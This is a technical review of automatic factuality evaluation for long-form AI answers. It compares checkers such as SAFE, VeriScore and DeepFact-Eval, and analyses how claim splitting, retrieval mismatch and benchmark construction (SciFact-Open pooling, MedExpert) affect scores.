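FActScore rewards short answers, because a model can leave out anything it isn't sure of. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by adding a kind of recall. It also replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, so it can check answers on many more topics. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *n* the number of claims checked, and *K* the number of supported claims that an ideal answer should have:

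- precision P = S / n
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

For the answer with 32 supported claims out of 40, and K = 64, precision is 0.80 and recall is 32/64, or 0.50. F1@64 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30, or about 0.62. The choice of K can decide which of two answers is better:

| Score | 32 of 40 claims supported | 10 of 10 claims supported |
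|---|---|---|
| Precision alone, as in FActScore | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1@10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| F1@64 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| F1@178 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The early SAFE results were calculated with K = 64 and K = 178. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64 (95.0) and F1@178 (66.4), while Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8) but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

SAFE needs step 2 of the pipeline because searching for a claim that only says "he" won't return useful evidence. FActScore could skip this step because it compares every claim with the article about one known person. SAFE has a model rewrite each claim to say who or what it is about, then decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

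Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that both extra steps were slow and expensive. The relevance check also removed 11% of 211 claims from five texts, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also split text too finely and kept statements that nobody needs to verify, such as "3.2 is a number".

Song and colleagues' own tool, VeriScore, made four main changes:

- It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state in the world, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
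- The model sees up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can write self-contained claims straight away.
- The claim itself is the search query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results.
- K is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers for each type of task, such as 26 for biographies.

Three annotators compared the two tools' claim lists for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The annotators also checked 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the results didn't address some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so "unsupported" usually means the search found too little evidence.

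### Successors and critics

Researchers still use these tools with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore and SAFE with GPT-5.4.

Several successors mainly save time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one small model to extract and verify all claims together, after the search has collected the evidence. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, searches for evidence only on claims the model isn't already confident about. This reduces the number of searches, but the verdicts on the other claims are closed-book. FaStFact also gives the verifier longer pieces of documents, because short snippets often lack the necessary detail.

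This lack of detail is a serious problem with specialised claims. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from deep research reports:

| Checker, using GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About three-fifths of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have beaten both older tools. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context and retrieves full documents. It then asks follow-up questions about each document and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. This costs $1.16 per claim. With GPT-5, its accuracy rose to 87.2%.

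The comparison probably favors DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because experts revised the answer key after reading the verdicts of earlier checkers, including the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts could reject its arguments, but they didn't see any from SAFE or VeriScore. I still think a lead of more than 27 points is too large for this alone to explain.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested how much VeriScore's results depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model under test. They used answers from a small Llama model and versions of it trained to be more factual:

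- **Relevance.** VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that doesn't address the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions, for the models that answered at length.
- **The value of K.** Adding or removing models changes the median number of claims. This moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for exactly the same answers.
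- **Splitting.** Two runs on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models.

Each of these choices mattered more than the model's training method, except possibly splitting, whose effect on the scores the researchers didn't isolate. The relevance figures are upper limits, because the model that filtered the claims also removed some relevant ones.

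The finding about evidence seems to conflict with *FactAlign* (2024), which replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect. The numbers of claims supported under the two sources had a correlation of 0.93, but counts that rise and fall together can still differ greatly in size. *FactAlign* also searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues allowed only one article per person. Many true facts about a person appear in other articles or nowhere in Wikipedia.

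Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it marked as supported but only 65% of those it marked as unsupported. A supported verdict from this kind of tool is therefore much more reliable than an unsupported one.

### How splitting can go wrong

Huang and colleagues judged whole sentences because they didn't trust the step that splits sentences into separate claims. *TriQua* (2026) lists the usual splitting errors as lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning. For example, a model might correctly write, "Among patients over 65, Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%." A bad split could produce "The trial included patients over 65" and "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%". The second claim leaves out the age limit, so the checker may reject a statement that the model never made.

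The opposite error occurs when the parts are true but the connection between them isn't. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one led to the other.

Splitting can also remove a source that the sentence itself names. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the original claim is that a Facebook post describes 11 photos as being from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method splits this into two claims that put less emphasis on the post. The checker may then investigate where the photos came from instead of what the post said.

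*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a sentence with several parts is left whole, models tend to accept it even if the evidence covers only some of them. But the benefit of splitting varies by dataset. In *CREDENCE*, FActScore-style splitting raised a checker's score from 0.54 to 0.75 on SciFact but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.49 on CovidFact. The paper's more cautious method improved both scores.

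Current models seem to make few outright mistakes when extracting claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 didn't make sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 9% of 120 passages from veterinary answers, but correcting them barely changed the scores. Biographies and textbook facts are easy to split, though, so I expect more errors with claims about causes or comparisons.

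Splitting a sentence into parts makes the last step of the pipeline stricter, even when the split is perfect. Suppose a sentence has four supported parts and the verifier has a 95% chance of accepting each one. If the verifier's errors are independent and the sentence passes only when all four parts do, the sentence has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of passing.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) examined when splitting a claim helps the verifier. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the news passages that settle each part. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true, using either the passages matched to each part or all the evidence for the whole claim, repeated after every part. In some tests, it also received verdicts on the parts.

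| Verdicts supplied for the parts | All evidence repeated | Evidence matched to each part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by the same model | 0.434 | 0.596 |

These are macro-F1 scores. Without any splitting, the model scored 0.564.

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only if the evidence matches the parts and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. The clear gain, from 0.564 to 0.627, required correct verdicts that a real checker wouldn't have. With matched evidence alone, the model did slightly worse than with no splitting. Matched evidence with predicted verdicts gave 0.596, but this improvement over the unsplit claim was about as large as the variation between runs.

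On two other datasets, COVID-Fact and MMM-Fact, Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated evidence without verdicts. Splitting claims made little difference on COVID-Fact and lowered the score on MMM-Fact from 0.755 to 0.688. None of these tests involved a search. An open-domain checker has to find matching evidence for every part, and a short part such as "The trial was large" makes a poor search query.

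### Testing the search by itself

A final verdict doesn't show whether the search worked, so some benchmarks score the search separately. *FactIR* (V and Setty, 2025) is one such benchmark, built from the logs of Factiverse, a fact-checking company. It has 100 claims that users wanted to check, a frozen collection of 90,047 documents, and 1,413 judgments by fact-checkers and journalists on whether a document helps to verify a claim. Documents that refute a claim also count as relevant.

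The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. On average, its top ten results contained 42.1% of the relevant documents. Semantic search turns the claim and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the claim's. The best semantic model found 48.0% in its top ten, but most of the others did worse than BM25. With 100 results, the best methods found about 80% of the relevant documents.

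A checker that reads ten results will therefore miss about half of the useful documents. One good document can be enough to check a claim, so the checker won't necessarily fail on half of the claims. With about 14 judgments per claim, some claims may also have more relevant documents than fit in the top ten.

### One checker, four sources of evidence

Vladika and Matthes measured how the source of evidence affects the final verdict by changing only the source and keeping the same sentence selector and verifier. They searched 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and 6.6 million Wikipedia articles. In both cases, the checker retrieved ten documents and gave the verifier the ten sentences most similar to the claim. For Google, the verifier read the snippets of the top ten results. The researchers didn't train the selector or the verifier on the test datasets.

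The claims came from four datasets. SciFact and PubMedQA contain research claims based on medical abstracts, HealthFC has everyday health questions, and CoVert has medical claims from Twitter. In the table below, the two figures for PubMed and Wikipedia are for keyword and semantic search. I calculated the last column from the number of supported and refuted claims in each dataset.

| Dataset | Gold evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Accepting every claim |
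|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 82.8 | 76.1 / 76.8 | 74.8 / 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA | 77.3 | 70.3 / 74.5 | 73.1 / 73.2 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC | 81.9 | 69.7 / 72.0 | 73.1 / 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| CoVert | 83.4 | 79.5 / 76.2 | 75.2 / 82.5 | 72.3 | 85.7 |

The scores are F1 for the "supported" label. Google appears to match gold evidence on SciFact and beat it on PubMedQA, which Vladika and Matthes call an artefact. The claims in both datasets come from sentences in PubMed abstracts, and Google could find the exact sentence behind a claim. The verifier then mostly had to compare the claim with the sentence it came from. The PubMed collection should contain most of the same abstracts, so Google's advantage was probably that it ranked the right one higher. Snippets can also contain another website's verdict on the claim.

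HealthFC and CoVert are more realistic because their claims came from the public. On both, evidence from Google scored 7 to 11 points below gold evidence, and Wikipedia with semantic search did better than Google. Wikipedia often cites systematic reviews, which combine many studies, while a PubMed search may return a single study that contradicts them. For example, on whether vitamin C prevents colds, the Wikipedia passage summarised a review and led to the correct verdict, "refuted". The PubMed passage suggested that patients might try vitamin C as a treatment, which led to the incorrect verdict "supported".

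Vladika and Matthes describe the open-domain scores as remarkably close to those with gold evidence. The last column of the table makes me doubt this. Accepting every claim would have scored higher than all eight PubMed results and seven of the eight Wikipedia results, and on CoVert it would have scored higher than even checking with gold evidence. When most claims are true, accepting the false ones barely lowers F1 for the "supported" label.

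Based on the published precision and recall, the checker rejected about 67% of the refuted claims in HealthFC with gold evidence, 20% with Wikipedia and semantic search, and 10% with Google. The F1 scores for the same three tests are 81.9, 76.5 and 74.5, which greatly understate this loss.

Leaving out the claims labelled "not enough information" also makes open search look easier here. This excluded 423 of HealthFC's 750 claims and 416 of the initial 1,109 SciFact claims. Every remaining claim had a definite answer, and the verifier could choose only "supported" or "refuted". Even if the search returned nothing useful, guessing "supported" would still be right for 62% to 75% of the claims, depending on the dataset. With the excluded claims included, the verifier would also have had to recognise when ten passages on the right topic didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

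## When retrieved evidence does not fit the claim

A search can return ten passages about the right drug and still give the verifier nothing that settles the claim. Retrieval mismatch is this gap between the evidence that search returns and the evidence needed to judge the claim. Take the claim that Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12% among patients over 65. A mismatch can arise in three ways:

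1. The evidence isn't in the collection. The trial report may have come out after someone saved the collection, for example.
2. The evidence is in the collection, but the search misses it. The top ten results cover Drug D's side effects, and the trial report ranks fortieth.
3. The search finds related evidence with a different scope, population or unit. It may return a result for adults of all ages, or the number of days patients spent in hospital instead of the number of admissions.

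Retrieved evidence can be on the right topic and still not match the claim. In the vitamin C error that Vladika and Matthes reported, the claim was about preventing colds, but the PubMed passage was about treating them. A larger collection helps with missing evidence, and a better search program helps with evidence that is hard to find, but neither necessarily helps with this kind of mismatch.

Closed-evidence benchmarks largely avoid the problem of missing evidence. For example, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues check their 800 peer-review claims against the manuscript under review. These benchmarks may also rarely test how verifiers handle differences in scope. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorts the reasoning in about 24,100 verdicts on LLM-AggreFact into six patterns, including handling differences in scope. The most common by far was finding a passage that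 directly matches or contradicts the claim.

### A simple model of the loss

Let *m* be the chance that fitting evidence reaches the verifier, *v* the verifier's accuracy when it does, and *g* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = m × v + (1 − m) × g

Suppose the collection has the deciding evidence for 90% of claims, the search finds it for 80% of those, and what it finds fits the claim in 75% of the remaining cases. Then m = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. If v = 0.9 and g = 0.4, accuracy is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.4, or about 0.67. With these invented values, fixing one part at a time gives:

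| Change | m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| The collection has evidence for every claim | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The search finds all the evidence in the collection | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| The evidence found always fits the claim | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| The verifier never misjudges fitting evidence | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The benefit of better evidence depends on the difference between *v*, how often a verifier is right with fitting evidence, and *g*, how often it is right without it. If the two are close, better search will hardly change the verifier's score.

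*g* can be well above zero because a verifier can guess or rely on what it learned in training. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the supplied text didn't contain enough information.

The final score therefore doesn't show how often the evidence fitted the claim. A verifier might have fitting evidence for 20% of claims (m = 0.2) and judge 90% of those correctly (v = 0.9), along with 61% of the rest (g = 0.61). Its accuracy would also be about 0.67, but its verdicts on 80% of claims wouldn't rest on fitting evidence.

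The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that *v* and *g* stay the same when the search improves, although claims with hard-to-find evidence may also be harder to judge. It also doesn't cover claims whose correct label is "not enough information", because no evidence settles them.

### From 5,000 abstracts to 500,000

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which has 1,409 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Annotators wrote the claims from citing sentences in scientific papers, without seeing the cited abstracts. An expert then negated some of the claims to create false ones. Other annotators compared each claim with the abstracts cited in its source sentence and found evidence for or against 63% of the claims.

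The collection was built around these claims. It contains the cited abstracts and distractors, which are abstracts that the same papers cite in other paragraphs. A system can either search the collection or receive the gold abstracts directly, but even the search covers only about 5,000 documents.

*SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) keeps 279 of the 300 test claims and enlarges the collection from 5,000 to 500,000 abstracts. The new abstracts were drawn at random from about 6.5 million articles in medicine and biology. For each claim, a system has to find every abstract that supports or refutes it and label each one correctly. F1 is calculated over claim-abstract pairs.

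All five systems scored much lower on the large collection:

| System | F1, 5,000 abstracts | F1, 500,000 abstracts | Precision, 500,000 | Recall, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 68.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 67.2 |
| ParagraphJoint | 69.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiVerS | 72.5 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 40.7 |
| MultiVerS-10 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| ARSJoint | 71.2 | 41.4 | 46.1 | 37.6 |

F1 fell by 16 to 32 points, but the systems failed in different ways. VerT5erini, trained without extra irrelevant abstracts, accepted far too many of them on the large collection, and its precision fell from 64.0% to 25.0%. MultiVerS, trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, kept its precision, but its recall fell from 71.2% to 40.7%. MultiVerS-10, the same system trained with ten irrelevant abstracts instead of 20, had much closer precision and recall.

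Some later scores reported under the name SciFact-Open come from a much easier test. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy on "SciFact-Open", but describes the dataset as 809 claims with 2,064 abstracts. SciFact's training set also has 809 claims, so the test was probably a version of the original SciFact dataset.

### Building an answer key by pooling

With 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts, there are about 140 million pairs to judge. Wadden and colleagues chose which ones to check by pooling, a method from research on search engines in which people judge only the documents that existing systems consider most promising. It had five steps:

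1. A search program retrieves 50 abstracts for each claim.
2. Four of the systems in the table (all but ARSJoint) estimate how likely each abstract is to support or refute the claim.
3. Each system's 250 most confident pairs, counted across all claims, go into the pool.
4. An expert annotator judges each pair in the pool, and a second annotator checks any label that says there is evidence.
5. Every pair that nobody has judged counts as "no evidence".

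The four lists overlapped, so the pool had 732 pairs instead of 1,000. The annotators found evidence in 251 of them, or 34%. With 209 pairs from the original SciFact, the answer key had 460 pairs.

The last step can penalise correct findings. If a new system finds an abstract that supports a claim, but none of the four pooled systems had it among their top 250 pairs, the finding is scored as an error. This problem grows as search improves. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes how old test collections become less useful for distinguishing between systems as new systems find relevant documents that nobody has judged.

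### How much of the fall comes from unjudged abstracts

Wadden and colleagues ran several checks on the answer key:

- **Known evidence.** They tested whether pooling would have found the 209 pairs from the original SciFact. The search retrieved 187 of them (89%), and 171 (82%) would have entered the pool.
- **Depth.** Judging each system's top 50 pairs uncovered 83 pairs with evidence, while going from 200 to 250 pairs per system added only 24. The last 25 pairs per system changed each F1 score by less than 2%.
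- **Number of systems.** Adding a fourth system to the pool still changed the F1 scores of VerT5erini and MultiVerS by about 10%.
- **Leaving a system out.** They rescored each system as if its own predictions had not entered the pool. MultiVerS barely changed, from 52.4 to 51.6, but the other three lost about 15% of their F1, or 6 to 8 points.

ARSJoint became available too late to be included in the pool, so it always has the disadvantage measured in the last check. If inclusion would have helped it as much as it helped most of the other systems, unjudged abstracts explain perhaps 6 to 8 points of its 30-point fall.

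They explain almost none of MultiVerS's 20-point fall. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted about 250 pairs, and the annotators judged roughly that many of its predictions. Its precision also stayed the same. It lost points because it failed to recognise evidence in the answer key.

The result for VerT5erini is less certain. The same calculation gives about 1,240 predicted pairs, far more than the 732 in the pool, so nobody read many of the abstracts counted as its errors. Most of them probably are errors, because only a small minority of the pairs added in the last stage of pooling had evidence, and VerT5erini assigned lower confidence to the pairs that came after.

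An incomplete answer key can also make scores too high. If no pooled system found a piece of evidence, no system loses recall for missing it. If pooling caught 82% of the new evidence too, the key lacks about 55 pairs. The real number could be higher, because the systems agreed much less on the new abstracts than on the original ones.

This also limits what SciFact-Open can measure about search. All 251 new pairs and 187 of the 209 original pairs came from the 50 abstracts retrieved for each claim. The search therefore retrieved at least 95% of the evidence in the answer key, but evidence it missed had little chance of entering the key. Most of the measured fall comes from how the systems judge the retrieved abstracts, many of which are close to the topic but irrelevant to the claim.

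### Narrower, broader and conflicting evidence

Even when an abstract counted as evidence, it often didn't match the claim exactly. Annotators compared the scope of the claim and the abstract for 206 pairs:

| Relationship | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The evidence matches the claim | 115 |
| The evidence is more specific | 53 |
| The evidence is more general | 18 |
| The evidence is about something closely related | 20 |

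The last three rows add up to 91 pairs, or 44%. In one example, the claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reports only that they prolong survival in women with gynaecological cancer.

The answer key labels this abstract as support. Wadden and colleagues follow a rule from FEVER under which evidence for a special case supports the general claim, while evidence against a special case counts as "not enough information". By this rule, a trial showing that Drug D reduced admissions among patients over 65 would support the claim that it reduced admissions in general. This standard is weaker than support as defined for attribution, because a reader can accept the trial's result without accepting the general claim. A system could therefore score well on SciFact-Open while accepting overstatements that a citation checker should catch.

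The annotators also rewrote each of the 91 mismatched claims to fit its evidence. The hospital example became a claim that teaching hospitals provide better *gynaecological cancer* care. Wadden and colleagues suggest that future systems could write such revisions, so that users could see what the evidence does support.

A larger collection also brings more disagreement between sources. In the original SciFact, no claim had both supporting and refuting abstracts. In SciFact-Open, 16 (20%) of the 81 claims with evidence from at least two abstracts have both. For the claim that weight-loss surgery harms mental health, one abstract links the surgery to more self-harm and mental disorders, and another reports improvements in depressive symptoms and self-esteem.

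Many of these conflicts come from differences in scope. Drinking alcohol may raise the overall risk of cancer but lower the risk of thyroid cancer, so one abstract can support a claim about alcohol and cancer while another contradicts it, even if both are right. SciFact-Open can handle this because it scores each abstract separately, unlike a checker that has to give one verdict per claim.

### Medical answers with errors that clinicians found

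*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether open-domain checkers can find errors in chatbots' medical answers. It uses MedExpert, a set of 540 questions and answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the false statements. Five clinicians then reviewed the 225 sentences marked as false and kept 86 as errors. The other 139 serve as the correct sentences in a smaller test set, MedExpert-gold.

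The checker splits each sentence into claims and retrieves ten passages per claim from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from medical abstracts and textbooks. A verifier labels each claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". In the main results, the checker finds an error in a sentence only if the verifier labels at least one of its claims "refuted".

With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the best of four search methods found 22 of the 86 errors (25.6%). Replacing the collection with Google, Google Scholar or both lowered this to between 15.1% and 17.4%. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 17.5% to 35.7% for the best result, but there is no sign that searching the web helped. GPT-5.4 found the same share of errors at its high reasoning setting as at its low one, despite using about eight times as many reasoning tokens.

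The result depends heavily on which labels count as finding an error:

| Labels that count as an error | Errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

Even under the broadest rule, the checker missed 38 of the 86 errors because it had labelled every claim in those sentences "supported". Its reasons matched the clinicians' in 38 of the 48 sentences it flagged.

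One missed error shows how a reputable page can mislead a verifier. A chatbot had written that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician marked this as false because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 correctly refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection that define the condition as a measured drop in blood pressure. But when Google returned a hospital's patient page that uses the two terms interchangeably, GPT-5.4 labelled the claim "supported".

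Huang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rate 200 retrieved passages from each search method. For the best method, 56.5% of the passages were about exactly the right drug, condition or procedure, but only 27% had the right scope. 14.5% met all five standards; the other three were being trustworthy, taking a position on the claim, and being a complete piece of text. That still averages more than one good passage in ten, so many claims may have had usable evidence among many passages that fell short.

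More relevant passages mostly led the verifier to accept more claims. The verifier found "no evidence" for 26% of claims with MedCPT, a widely used medical search model, compared with 8% with the best method. "Supported" verdicts rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, while "refuted" verdicts rose only from 5.0% to 7.1%.

Some mismatches can be resolved only by a calculation. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a passage that recommends 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A verifier has to assume a body weight to compare the two. At 60 kg, the recommended dose is 300 to 600 mg, so the claimed dose falls within the range.

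The reference labels are uncertain. The clinicians rejected 62% of the original error labels, which suggests that experts often disagree about what counts as a factual error. They also saw six verifiers' verdicts and reasoning while reviewing the sentences, which may have moved the reference labels closer to the verifiers' judgments. If so, 25.6% is too generous.

### Why scores on different datasets are hard to compare

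Huang and colleagues ran the same checker on several older datasets and attribute its much better results there to evidence that is more complete, easier to find and closer to the claims. These three explanations roughly correspond to the three causes of mismatch. But the datasets also have different claims:

| Dataset | Gold sources in the collection | False claims or sentences | Errors found | F1 for errors |
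|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 32% | 78.7% | 72.5 |
| HealthVer | 42% | 18% | 37.5% | 38.9 |
| CovidFact | 14% | 68% | 33.7% | 49.7 |
| MedExpert, all sentences | Unknown | 2% | 17.0% | 8.4 |

The share of errors found rises with the share of gold sources in the collection. F1 doesn't follow the same order, because it also depends on how common false claims are. CovidFact has a higher F1 than HealthVer despite having fewer of its sources in the collection, probably because most of its claims are false, which makes high precision easier to achieve. MedExpert's F1 is only 8.4 partly because few of its sentences have errors. On MedExpert-gold, where 38% of the sentences have errors, the same checker has an F1 of 35.2.

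The claims differ in difficulty too. SciFact's claims are short statements of a single finding, and an abstract often matches them closely. MedExpert's claims come from advice to patients, and a clinician may object to a statement that no published abstract discusses. A comparison across these datasets can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the claims.

### The same claims with easy and hard searches

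A better test keeps the claims fixed and changes only the collection searched. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues did this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), using 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. They first searched small collections containing only annotated evidence, with 46 and 52 passages for the two FEVER datasets and a separate collection for each AVeriTeC claim. They then searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages for the FEVER datasets and the full set of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The same open 9-billion-parameter model judged the claims both times.

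Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points on the full collections. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or run its own searches didn't recover the loss. For AVeriTeC, the evidence also changed from annotators' answers to raw web pages, so collection size isn't the only possible cause of the drop.

In the small stores, where search is easy, the search retrieved all the gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted", and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of those 33 claims, and the program's automatic rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

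One of these rules allows a "supported" verdict only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. For a false claim about Labor Day, the model found the right sentence and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported". Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In an overall accuracy score, this would be one more error, and a developer might try to fix it with a better search program even though the model had already found the right sentence.

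On the two Wikipedia datasets, the fall in accuracy came from claims whose correct label is "not enough information". A likely reason is that a store of about 50 passages contains few that look relevant to such a claim, while a search of 20 million will nearly always find some. The formula above leaves out this kind of error, which comes from accepting evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

### Right verdicts without the right paper

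Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, paired SciFact's claims with an even larger collection, all of PubMed. Two small Gemini models judged 100 claims under four conditions: from memory, with the top five results from a search using the claim itself, with up to four searches of their own, and with the abstracts SciFact supplies.

Using the claim as the query found a gold abstract for only 4 of the 64 claims with evidence (6%). PubMed normally requires a result to match every term in the query, so long sentences make poor queries. The models' own queries were shorter, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and found a gold abstract for 19% and 20% of the claims. Search is far easier when the right document is already supplied. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), which searched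 within the source abstract for each of 166 SciFact claims, the top five sentences included a gold sentence for 94% of the claims.

The models that wrote their own queries rarely found a gold abstract, but they were right on 62% of all claims. When they saw no gold abstract for a claim that had one, they gave the right verdict 75% of the time. They may have found other papers with the same result, since PubMed is much larger than SciFact's collection, or they may have relied on memory.

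With SciFact's abstracts, accuracy rose to 86% and 79%. Saglain concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, and that reasoning is not. The results look different when the claims with and without evidence are separated. The published accuracy and recall figures imply these numbers of correct verdicts:

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1: 64 claims with evidence | Gemini 3.1: 36 without | Gemini 3.5: 64 claims with evidence | Gemini 3.5: 36 without |
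|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 | 2 | 53 | 6 |
| Results for the claim as a query | 27 | 26 | 20 | 29 |
| Results of its own searches | 50 | 12 | 47 | 15 |
| SciFact's abstracts | 58 | 28 | 48 | 31 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 points higher with SciFact's abstracts than with its own searches. Almost all of that gain came from claims labelled "not enough information". On the claims with evidence, it got only one more verdict right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 24 points, 16 of them from claims labelled "not enough information".

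Those labels are based only on the cited abstracts. If a model finds another paper in PubMed that supports the claim and correctly answers "supported", the answer is scored as wrong. Saglain notes that some of the apparent errors may come from such evidence. The gap of 17 to 24 points therefore reflects both imperfect search and a change in what the correct answer should be.

The table also shows that poor evidence can be worse than none. Answering from memory, each model was right on 53 of the 64 claims with evidence. When given abstracts retrieved using the claim as the query, they were right on 27 and 20, because they often, and reasonably, judged the mostly irrelevant abstracts insufficient. The accuracy without fitting evidence, *g*, therefore depends on what the search returns instead.

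When a model gives a correct verdict from memory, the reader has no evidence to check. When Saglain asked the models to cite papers from memory, 327 of the 335 PubMed numbers they gave were real, but another model judged only 3 of those 327 papers relevant to the claim. For one claim about immune-system proteins, a model cited a paper on eyeglasses for children. When the models ran their own searches, 67% of the papers they cited were relevant, though the share that support the verdict could be lower. The study has only 100 claims, and it found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between the three methods that worked without SciFact's abstracts.

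### Better search with little gain in accuracy

Better search can make little difference for numerical claims when the verifier uses evidence poorly. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) collects about 15,000 real claims with numbers or dates and 165,700 pieces of web evidence. It compares searching with the claim itself to searching with several queries that a language model wrote after reading a professional fact-checker's explanation of the verdict. A real checker wouldn't have that explanation, so the second method is a best case.

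| Evidence | Share of relevant evidence in the top ten | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2% | 50.7 |
| Search with the claim | 32% | 66.5% | 55.3 |
| Search with the best-case queries | 54% | 66.5% | 58.9 |
| The fact-checker's own explanation | – | 69.7% | 62.9 |

The better queries found far more of the relevant evidence, but accuracy didn't change. The formula helps explain why. The verifier, a small model trained on the benchmark, was right 63.2% of the time with no evidence and 69.7% of the time with the explanation professionals had written. If these figures stand in for *g* and *v*, the two are only 6.5 points apart. Judging by the search results, the better queries might have raised *m* by 0.22, which would then add about 1.4 points to accuracy.

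Macro-F1 rose because errors shifted between labels. F1 for claims with conflicting evidence rose from 31.0 to 50.3, while F1 for true claims fell from 53.4 to 45.7. Searching with several queries retrieves more varied evidence, which helps when a claim is only partly true. On true claims, the extra evidence may have led the verifier to predict conflicts that weren't there.

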